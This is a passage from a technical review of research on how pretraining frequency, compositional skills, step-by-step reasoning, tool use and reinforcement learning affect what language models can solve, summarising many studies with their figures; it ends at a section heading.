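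Even so, accuracy fell faster with length than the formula predicts. Given 64 percent accuracy on pairs, the formula predicts between 41 and 51 percent on sequences of three, depending on how the errors are divided between steps and connections. Some functions lengthen the string, which probably makes later steps harder. In a similar experiment with sequences of four, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a final accuracy of about 61 percent with functions that preserve the string's length and 50 percent with the full set.

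Yuan and colleagues also found that the ability to connect steps carried over to another task. In the puzzle Countdown, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills through fine-tuning solved about 17 percent of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35 percent. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely. Reinforcement learning without any Countdown puzzles therefore doubled the model's success rate on Countdown, but only because the model already had the basic Countdown skills.

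Imitation did not work as well as reinforcement learning here. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers to the same pairs, it reached only 15 percent on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6 percent on sequences of three. On the parity task of Tsilivis and colleagues, training on similarly filtered answers was enough, perhaps because the base model already wrote out the complete method in some of its answers. But reinforcement learning updated the model after every small batch, learned from failures as well as successes, and used a much lower learning rate, so the comparison does not establish which part of it made the difference.

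### What the model has to practise

The need to practise combinations helps explain an earlier negative result. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill but almost always failed on problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded a combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks does improve the individual skills.

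The same pattern appears in larger models and on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs with reinforcement learning reached 69.4 percent accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 percent after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 percent. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the gains show greater reliability rather than a new ability.

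Supporters of the frequency view can reasonably object that, although the function names in the string experiment were new, Llama had been trained on a great deal of code, which is full of functions applied to the results of other functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this uncertainty in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by pretraining their own model on chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers improved the model at first, but the gains then stalled. However, the pretraining text contained chains, so this model also had some experience of connecting steps.

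### Combining memory with a new text

Every step in the string task is the same kind of operation. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, instead combined two different abilities: recalling facts learned in training and reading facts from a passage. They invented thousands of biographies, so no model could have already learned about the people in them. One question is about the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The passage names the editor, and the model has to recall the rest. Each question required linking two to five such facts.

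Most of the experiments used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the researchers fine-tuned it on combined questions, it correctly answered 90 percent of questions that followed a familiar chain of relations, but only 18 percent of those whose chain included a relation absent from the training questions. When they fine-tuned it on memory questions and passage questions separately, the corresponding scores were 35 and 24 percent. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then raised these scores to 73 and 51 percent. Reinforcement learning on more of the separate questions gave no such improvement, which agrees with the results for single string functions.

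Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning produced new solutions by comparing models before and after training, with up to 512 attempts per question. The model that had learned the two skills separately still performed better after reinforcement learning at 512 attempts, so training had expanded what it could solve within that budget. For the model that had already practised combined questions in fine-tuning, the advantage disappeared by 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had only sharpened that model's existing abilities. Models that lacked either skill did not generalise well after reinforcement learning.

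The researchers conclude that learning skills separately lets reinforcement learning create new strategies. But the model they started from already answered between 24 and 35 percent of combined questions correctly, so it had the strategy at least in part and was often rewarded for using it. The benefit was also narrower than the conclusion suggests. Over three training runs, the model that learned the skills separately averaged 48.8 percent on unfamiliar relations, against 31.5 percent for the model taught combinations directly. On new combinations of familiar relations, the most direct test of composition, the two models scored about the same, at 66.3 and 67.5 percent respectively.

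In another comparison, Cheng, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned models on small samples of combined questions until their accuracy roughly matched that of the model with separate skills. After the same reinforcement learning, the model with separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy, while the others barely improved. If gains depended only on average initial success, they should have been similar. However, models with the same average can have different chances of success on individual questions. For example, a model that always answers the same 30 percent of questions correctly and always fails the rest provides no useful training signal for reinforcement learning. The signal is much stronger if the model answers every question correctly 30 percent of the time.

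Adding links also did not always lower accuracy. On chains with unfamiliar relations, the model with separate skills scored about 60 percent with two links and 30 percent with five, close to the 28 percent expected if errors at each link were independent. On new combinations of familiar relations, it scored 75 percent with two links, 57 with three, 62 with four and 67 with five.

### The shape of a solution

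How steps fit together can matter as much as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used Countdown because every solution is an arithmetic expression whose structure can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation at the top and a smaller calculation on each side.

With four numbers, the tree can take three forms. In a balanced expression such as (A + B) ÷ (C + D), each side uses two numbers. In a left-heavy one such as (A × B + C) ÷ D, the longer calculation comes before the operator applied last, and in a right-heavy one such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), it comes after. A model writes from left to right, so in the right-heavy case it has to commit to "A ÷" before writing the divisor.

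Ordinary Countdown datasets would have made the effects of structure and frequency hard to separate. A random generator can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one, and the usual limits on the target make multiplication and division rarer still. Park and colleagues therefore chose each pattern first, then looked for numbers to fit it, which made all patterns about equally common. They trained models on puzzles with three and four numbers and recorded which patterns each model learned to use correctly.

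Despite equal frequencies, the models mastered balanced patterns before unbalanced ones. For expressions with division at the top, the share of correct answers at the end of training was as follows:

| Form of expression | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues regard the need to plan ahead as a fundamental obstacle. Their figures support this mainly for the smallest model. The two larger models scored only 1 to 3 points lower on right-heavy division than on left-heavy division, and with subtraction at the top, the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy expressions. The advantage of balanced expressions is more consistent.

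Models trained on the same task with supervised fine-tuning learned the patterns in a different order and had no special difficulty with right-heavy expressions. The puzzles and their frequencies therefore cannot explain the order by themselves. The orders probably differ because supervised training gives the model each correct next symbol, including the "A ÷" whose purpose only becomes clear later, while in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the whole expression before it earns the reward.

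The researchers also removed one pattern, A ÷ B + C, and all its four-number extensions from training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use them anyway, first the short pattern and then the longer ones. Before training, the model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles where they worked, so training taught it when to use them.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the test that the frequency views need, with many skills in one model and their frequencies under control. It shows that a model can learn equally frequent skills at different speeds, but not that structure acts independently of success probability, because Park and colleagues did not equalise how often the model initially solved each pattern. The model may learn right-heavy expressions late simply because it rarely finds one by chance.

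### When a model knows every part and still fails

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that a model can master all the steps and still be unable to learn some short combinations of them. The experiment used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 27401 into 74012, and G then turns that into 04012. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a solution earned a reward only if every intermediate step was right.

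Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt at new problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
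| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

All three models trained on F and G separately carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any new combined problems in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then improved only Gemma, because Gemma had very occasionally solved one of the problems used for training. Qu found that it solved 6 of 2,000 such problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or about one success in 21,000 attempts if it solved each of the six only once. A hundred combined examples were enough for the other two models to improve as well.

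Based on these and earlier results, Qu proposes describing a base model by two measurements. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces complete correct solutions, estimated by pass@k with as many attempts as is practical. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each step when given the correct intermediate result and the next operation. Qu scores coverage by the least reliable step, since one weak step can spoil a solution.

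The two measurements define three regimes. If both are high, the model is in the amplification regime, and ordinary reinforcement learning should make its existing solutions more reliable. A model that knows the steps but rarely completes a solution is composition-limited, and may need combined examples, easier starting problems, or rewards for intermediate steps. A model that rarely completes a solution and lacks some of the steps is acquisition-limited, and developers should teach it those steps through mid-training or fine-tuning. A model that solves the problems but fails the test of the supposed steps probably uses another method, or the test is faulty.

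The experiment supports the measure of complete solutions much better than the measure of steps. Models trained on F and 300 combined examples scored close to zero on G alone, but used it correctly within some longer solutions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, such a model started at 0.5 percent and reached 40 percent, while a model that had mastered both operations and seen 100 combined examples started at 5 percent and reached only 31 percent. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that primitive coverage improves predictions once full-solution support is known. Scoring a task by its weakest step also ignores the task's length. If every step is 90 percent reliable, a ten-step task and a hundred-step task both have a coverage of 90 percent, but the first would succeed about 35 percent of the time and the second about 0.003 percent.

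The test is also very small, with only two trivial operations and three models under 2 billion parameters. A larger model trained on a wide range of multi-step work might combine F and G without any examples.

### How far this returns to success probability

Qu's result seems to contradict that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model succeeded without any combined examples before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar conflict. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked only if supervised training had included chains of two, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

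The difference probably comes from how often the models succeeded on their own. Llama could already solve many pairs of string functions given enough attempts, so practice on pairs earned rewards from the start. Starting with longer chains is much harder. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, models trained with reinforcement learning directly on sequences of four functions stayed below 3 percent accuracy. Models that first had supervised training on combinations reached 40 to 48 percent before reinforcement learning and 50 to 61 percent after it, with half the training budget. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions, also finds that reinforcement learning after supervised training on combinations substantially improves accuracy on new combinations.

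Knowing the component skills is therefore no substitute for occasional success, but it does make success more likely. In Qu's experiment, with 100 combined examples, models that knew both operations succeeded 5 to 55 percent of the time, while models that knew only F never succeeded.

The compositional view also explains how a model's success probability can rise on a task it never practises. Suppose a model performs single steps perfectly but connects two of them correctly only 5 percent of the time. It solves one in 20 two-step problems, which need one connection, but only one in 8,000 four-step problems, which need three. Practice on two-step problems earns regular rewards. If it raises the reliability of each connection to 80 percent, the model will solve about half of four-step problems the first time it tries them. Those problems would have seemed out of reach judging by the initial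 success probability, and the training data never included any.

Frequency could still affect how soon a model learns primitive skills. These experiments either included a primitive skill in training or left it out. None made some primitives much rarer than others to test whether combinations that depend on the rarer ones emerged later.

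## Whether longer reasoning and tool use remove frequency effects

If a model can build new solutions from familiar steps, longer reasoning should make the frequency of the whole problem matter less, and tools might weaken its effect further. If a long derivation or a lookup can fully make up for limited exposure to material in pretraining, accuracy should no longer depend on how often that material appeared. But the model still predicts each step, search query and line of code from statistics it learned in pretraining. If those statistics keep affecting the result, rare material should still cause more errors or take more work.

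Longer reasoning may remove frequency effects for procedures but not for facts. A model can rebuild a procedure from its parts. If it can count through the alphabet, it can in principle decode a message in which every letter is shifted 12 places, even if it has hardly ever seen such a message. An arbitrary fact, such as the birthplace of an obscure painter, has no such parts, so a model can't derive it by reasoning from general knowledge.

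### How intermediate steps replace a rare inference

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose in *Why think step by step?* that intermediate steps help a model, even though they add no new information about the world, because each training text tends to cover a small group of closely related things. Pages about France usually name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but pages about France rarely describe the climate of its capital. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can rely on two common connections instead of one rare one.

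Suppose a body of text connects France with Paris 100,000 times, Paris with its climate 20,000 times, and France directly with its capital's climate 50 times. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a connection, it learns the first two but not the third. It can then answer a question about the climate of France's capital only if it first writes out "Paris".

In terms of probability, if A affects C only through B, then

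P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) · P(B|A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose A, B and C are each true half the time, B matches A in nine cases out of ten, and C matches B in nine cases out of ten. When A is true, C is true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never seen A and C together tends to answer with C's overall frequency, 0.5. It can get to 0.82 by going through B.

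Prystawski and colleagues prove that, when variables form a chain and training shows only neighbouring pairs, reasoning through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly. Their idealised learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together, only the penalty applies, so the direct estimate contains no information about how they are related. For neighbours, the estimate mixes the true relationship with the uniform one, and chaining these estimates preserves part of the true relationship.

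They then tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. They built ten artificial networks of 100 true-or-false variables, in which some variables directly influence others. From each network they generated a million training samples, each giving the values of a few variables from one neighbourhood. They picked 50 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly connected, and kept 25 of these pairs from appearing together in any sample. At test time, the model received the value of one variable in a pair and had to estimate the probability of the other. It either answered directly, first filled in the variables on the path between them, or generated variables of its own choosing until it reached the target.

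On pairs that had never appeared together in training, the model was clearly more accurate when it worked through relevant intermediate steps than when it answered directly. It did about as well with steps it chose itself as with ideal steps supplied by the researchers, while irrelevant steps did not help. On the 25 pairs that could appear together in training, direct estimates were already almost perfect, so reasoning was unnecessary.

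The benefit of intermediate steps depended on how the researchers grouped the variables in the training samples. When each sample included nearly the whole network, the steps made little difference. When samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model never learned reliable connections, and its estimates stayed close to each variable's overall frequency whether or not it wrote out steps. With the right grouping, step-by-step estimates became very accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly all the variables together, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to match that accuracy when answering directly.

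Reasoning therefore made the frequency of the complete inference unimportant, but only where the model had learned each connection well from common examples. This supports the compositional view, though the frequency of individual steps may still matter. The experiment did not test progressively rarer connections, so it does not show how quickly reasoning fails when one step is uncommon.

### Rare answers and rare tasks

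Before reasoning models existed, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that training on next-word prediction would make language models more accurate when the answer is a probable piece of text and when the task is common on the internet, even for tasks with a single correct answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found both effects. GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13 percent when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was probable and 53 percent when it was improbable.

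McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of task frequency by comparing common and rare versions of equally complex tasks. GPT-4 correctly translated 42 percent of sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but 23 percent into a rare form. They also compared two ciphers, one that shifts letters by 13 places and one that shifts them by 12. The first appears over 100 times more often in internet text. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it turned the same sentence into a fluent but incorrect warning about the apocalypse.

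A model's accuracy could depend on how probable the correct answer is as text, even when the rules completely determine that answer. Suppose the letters a model has decoded favour the correct sentence over a more common wrong one by 100 to 1, but its general expectations about text favour the wrong sentence by 1,000 to 1. The wrong sentence is then ten times as likely. Decoding each letter more carefully might raise the evidence for the correct sentence to 100,000 to 1, making it 100 times as likely as the wrong one. More reasoning can therefore overcome a bias towards common answers without removing it, and the least common answers need the most reasoning.

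In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the 45-point gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap. On all four tasks where the group varied the answer's probability, o1-preview also tended to use more reasoning tokens for improbable answers.

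Task frequency had a weaker effect. At first, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks, often close to 100 percent. McCoy and colleagues then made two of the tasks harder, and o1 did better on the common versions. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers with less probable answers, it did better with the common shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

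A model can also use more tokens on a rare version of a task even when its accuracy barely changes. When o1 formed acronyms, it was 100 percent accurate using the first letter of each word and 99.9 percent accurate using the second, which is a much rarer task, but it used far more tokens on the rare version. For three of the five tasks, token use was almost identical across the common and rare versions, so rarity did not always increase it.

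McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the remaining effects. The model may favour probable text while it writes each step, or it may favour chains of reasoning that lead to more plausible-looking answers. They could not tell which, because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning and reports only its length. The comparison with GPT-4 also cannot isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models differ in other ways. The results date from 2024, and a current model might get nearly all of the items right. A fair repetition would need to use harder items and measure tokens as well as accuracy.

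### Recalling rare facts without tools

Users can switch reasoning on or off in some newer models, so researchers can test its effect without changing the model's stored knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models, without tools, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

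To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to complete the text or answer a question about it. With reasoning off, the model had to succeed in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one of these tasks. To check recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions about the fact. Two followed the direction of the text, such as where the band Oasis played its first concert, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at that club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered all four correctly.

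GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the fifth of pages with the most views and the fifth with the fewest. For Gemini-3-Pro, the results were as follows, with recall measured only on stored facts and the last two rows calculated from the gains they report:

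| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |
| Share of recall failures removed by reasoning | 73% | 55% | |

Reasoning reduced the gap between popular and rare facts by roughly nine points, which Calderon and colleagues take to mean that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest. But popular facts had much less room to improve, and reasoning removed a larger share of their failures. The model failed on rare facts 2.4 times as often as on popular ones without reasoning, and about four times as often with it. With reasoning, rarity therefore caused fewer failures but better predicted which stored facts the model still missed.

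Reversed questions gave a different result. GPT-5's recall was 9 points lower when a question reversed the order of the original text, but only 2 points lower with reasoning. Reasoning removed about the same share of failures for questions in either order. The two comparisons come from different models, but they suggest that reasoning can nearly eliminate the difficulty of an unfamiliar question order and only part of the difficulty of an unfamiliar subject.

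Whether the model had stored a fact mattered much more than either of these. Reasoning let models trained for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 percent of those they had apparently not stored. Some facts recovered from the second group may have been good guesses, or stored facts that the test missed. These results roughly fit the idea that reasoning helps a model find a fact but cannot supply one it never learned.

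The study measures rarity by page views, which reflect a subject's popularity with readers, not how often it appears in training text. Wikipedia subjects are also fairly prominent, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in pretraining. A model may never store a fact that appears once in an obscure document, so the near-complete storage in these results probably does not extend to the rarest facts in the training data.

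### Why reasoning helps when there is nothing to derive

Intermediate steps have a clear use in a question about the climate of France's capital, but it is less obvious why they help with a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which required only one fact. With up to 100 attempts per question, all three models found more correct answers with reasoning on, and in some cases pass@k nearly doubled. In the set that labelled questions by complexity, there was no evidence that reasoning helped more with the complex ones.

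Additional computation was one cause of the gain from reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one set, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come simply from switching the model into reasoning mode. Filler never matched real reasoning, and on one set results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined beyond 4,000.

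The content of the reasoning accounted for most of the remaining benefit. The model often wrote down related facts before answering. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. The facts may help by making the prompt more like the text from which the model learned the answer. That would fit the storage test of Calderon and colleagues, in which Gemini-3-Pro, when given the original passage, produced many rare facts that it could not recall from a question alone.

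Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact recalled during reasoning, and found that invented facts made a wrong final answer substantially more likely. A model probably knows fewer related facts about an obscure subject and is more likely to get them wrong. If so, this may be one reason why reasoning removes a smaller share of failures on rare facts.

Models may also have room to improve at this kind of reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percent on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, which suggests that the models already reason well there by default. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve access to stored facts. But an average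 gain on general questions does not show whether rare facts benefit more than common ones, so it provides little evidence about whether such training weakens the effect of frequency.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A model with access to a database can answer questions about facts it has never stored. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of parameters a model needs to memorise facts with the number it needs to look them up. The facts are invented biographical details that give each person one value for each attribute, such as birthplace or occupation.

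For memorisation, they derive a lower limit by counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings. It needs a different setting for every possible set of facts, so

P ≥ (N/b) · Σ_a log2 V_a,

where N is the number of people and V_a is the number of possible values for attribute a. In their data, the four attributes could take 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 values, which makes about 31 bits per person. Other researchers have estimated that language models store around 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, each person requires about 16 parameters and each fact about four, however the model learns them.

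A lookup requires much less of the model, which only has to identify the attribute in the question, copy the person's name into a query, and copy the returned value into its answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can do this with a number of parameters that depends on the number of attributes but not the number of people, so the model doesn't have to grow as people are added to the database.

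They tested this with small transformers of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters and recorded the smallest one that could answer at least 95 percent of questions correctly. Models that memorised needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. For models that used the database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing after about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models mostly memorised their training data and did badly on new databases. With more, they learned to write queries that also worked for people who were not in the training data.

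Every lookup gives the model practice in writing queries, even if each person appears rarely. Houliston and colleagues found the same advantage when they fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Given enough facts, models learned to query the database in fewer than 20 training steps, while memorising took longer as the number of facts grew. Memorising also lowered the models' scores on a test of everyday language understanding, especially for small models, while learning to query barely changed them.

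These experiments varied the number of facts rather than how often each one appeared, and the database always contained the answer under the exact name in the question. Ordinary web search is harder because a model must recognise that it needs to search, choose search terms and decide which page to trust. Developers can train these skills with reinforcement learning. An obscure person may have few pages online or share a name with someone famous. Pretraining frequency could still affect any of these steps, even though the model no longer has to remember the fact.

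A model can carry out a procedure by writing and running a program. McCoy and colleagues suggest that code execution might avoid o1's sensitivity to probability. A program that shifts letters by 13 places can shift them by 12 if one number is changed, and it decodes improbable sentences as reliably as probable ones. Lin and Xu (2025) argue that a Python interpreter lets models use strategies that would take too many tokens to carry out in text. The model still has to write a correct program, and may do so less reliably when the task requires a rare algorithm or programming language.

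Facts and procedures are not always clearly distinct. In another experiment, Houliston and colleagues made members of a family more likely to share details such as a birthplace. As this likelihood increased, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the same number of facts. A model that has learned such a pattern can sometimes infer a rare fact it has not stored. But it will be wrong about people who do not fit the pattern unless it has stored the fact or can look it up.

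### How to settle the question

A decisive experiment would take items whose counts in the pretraining text are known and test each one at several reasoning lengths, with and without tools. None of the studies above did all of this. Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning on and off but used page views instead of text counts, while Houliston and colleagues controlled the data but did not vary the length of reasoning.

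The researchers would need a measure that does not shrink simply because accuracy approaches 100 percent. One option is to fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + s · log n

separately for each reasoning length, where p is the success probability, n is the item's count in the text, a is the general level of performance and s is the effect of frequency. If s = 0.5, an item that is 100 times more common has ten times the odds of success. A model might then solve 50 percent of rare items and 91 percent of common ones. If longer reasoning multiplied the odds by ten for every item, the figures would become 91 and 99 percent. The gap would fall from 41 points to 8 although s had not changed.

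Frequency effects would disappear only if s fell to zero as reasoning became longer, and Gemini-3-Pro's results do not move in that direction. Without reasoning, its odds of recalling a popular fact were about 3.2 times its odds of recalling a rare one. With reasoning, they were about 4.7 times as high. This comparison covers only one model and two levels of popularity, but it shows why a smaller gap in percentage points is not enough to conclude that frequency effects are disappearing.

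For procedures, researchers should separately count how often the complete task, its rarest step and the correct answer appear in the pretraining data. If reasoning works by recombining common steps, s should approach zero for the complete task but stay positive for the rarest step. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would separate the effect of additional computation from that of the steps themselves. Training a second model with the common and rare items swapped would control for differences in difficulty.

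Reasoning alone should help mainly with arbitrary facts the model has stored, so s should stay above zero when the range includes facts too rare to store. With a complete database, s should fall close to zero. If s stays positive with web search, the researchers could compare how often the model fails to search, writes a poor query or finds no reliable page. The last failure depends on what is available online, so it would remain even if the model searched perfectly.

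## Whether reinforcement learning reaches solutions the base model could not

Longer reasoning and tools help a model use what it already knows, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Researchers disagree about whether it adds solutions or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, training can't take the model beyond problems the base model could already sometimes solve, so pretraining sets the limit. If it also adds solutions, the limit can't be set by how often complete solutions appear in the pretraining text. It must depend on something else, such as the simpler skills the model can combine or the supply of tasks on which it sometimes succeeds.

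If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely, that would not prove that skill frequency in pretraining data explains the gains, because the base model may build its rare solutions from common steps. Finding that reinforcement learning reaches solutions the base model could not would be more informative, since it would rule out the version of this view that counts how often whole solutions appear in the data.

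### Where the curves cross

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used pass@k with large k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other groups had already trained these models with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first, and released the trained versions.

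The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues drew 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competition sets. On Olympiad problems, they drew 128 attempts per problem from the Qwen models and 1,024 from Llama. Each attempt could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME and still lost the lead. The same reversal occurred for coding models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and for a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images,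 although these had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

Lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model solved 23 problems before training and 20 after, including one it had not solved before.

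To see how coverage changes during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
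| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 on the same problems fell by about 3 points. The early losses were small. Across six training algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for the base model, and all six trained models finished slightly above the base model on MATH500. The results therefore fit sharpening well at first, but the model later loses coverage.

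A model trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every k. This control shows that the test can detect expansion.

Yue and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base models. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens on average, so it can be low even if a solution contains one very improbable step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4 percent, yet the base model would produce that token about once in a million tries.

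### Prolonged training

These runs may have been too short, or too focused on mathematics that the base models already covered. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model did not solve even with extensive sampling. Their method penalises drift from a reference model, which it resets periodically to sustain exploration. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the problems that became solvable with ProRL came from tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

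A later study, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), shares four authors with ProRL but reports less favourable results. It compared two ProRL models with their starting point, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Each model made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics question, up to 16,384 on a collection of logic puzzles and games, and 1,024 or 2,048 on other questions. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and the starting model both solved 2,388, the ProRL model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

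Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. The first ProRL model still outperformed the starting model at the largest number of attempts on three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring. On a harder version of graph colouring, it answered 96 percent of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28 percent with one attempt, against 4 percent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

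ProRL's claim is compatible with these totals. After training, the model could solve some puzzles it could not solve before, but it lost access to solutions for a larger number of other questions, so the net result depends on which questions a benchmark contains. Wu and colleagues found net losses for all eight trained models in their main comparison. They also found that expansion was temporary on two mathematics benchmarks, where coverage rose partway through training but ended below where it started.

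### Starting from pretraining checkpoints

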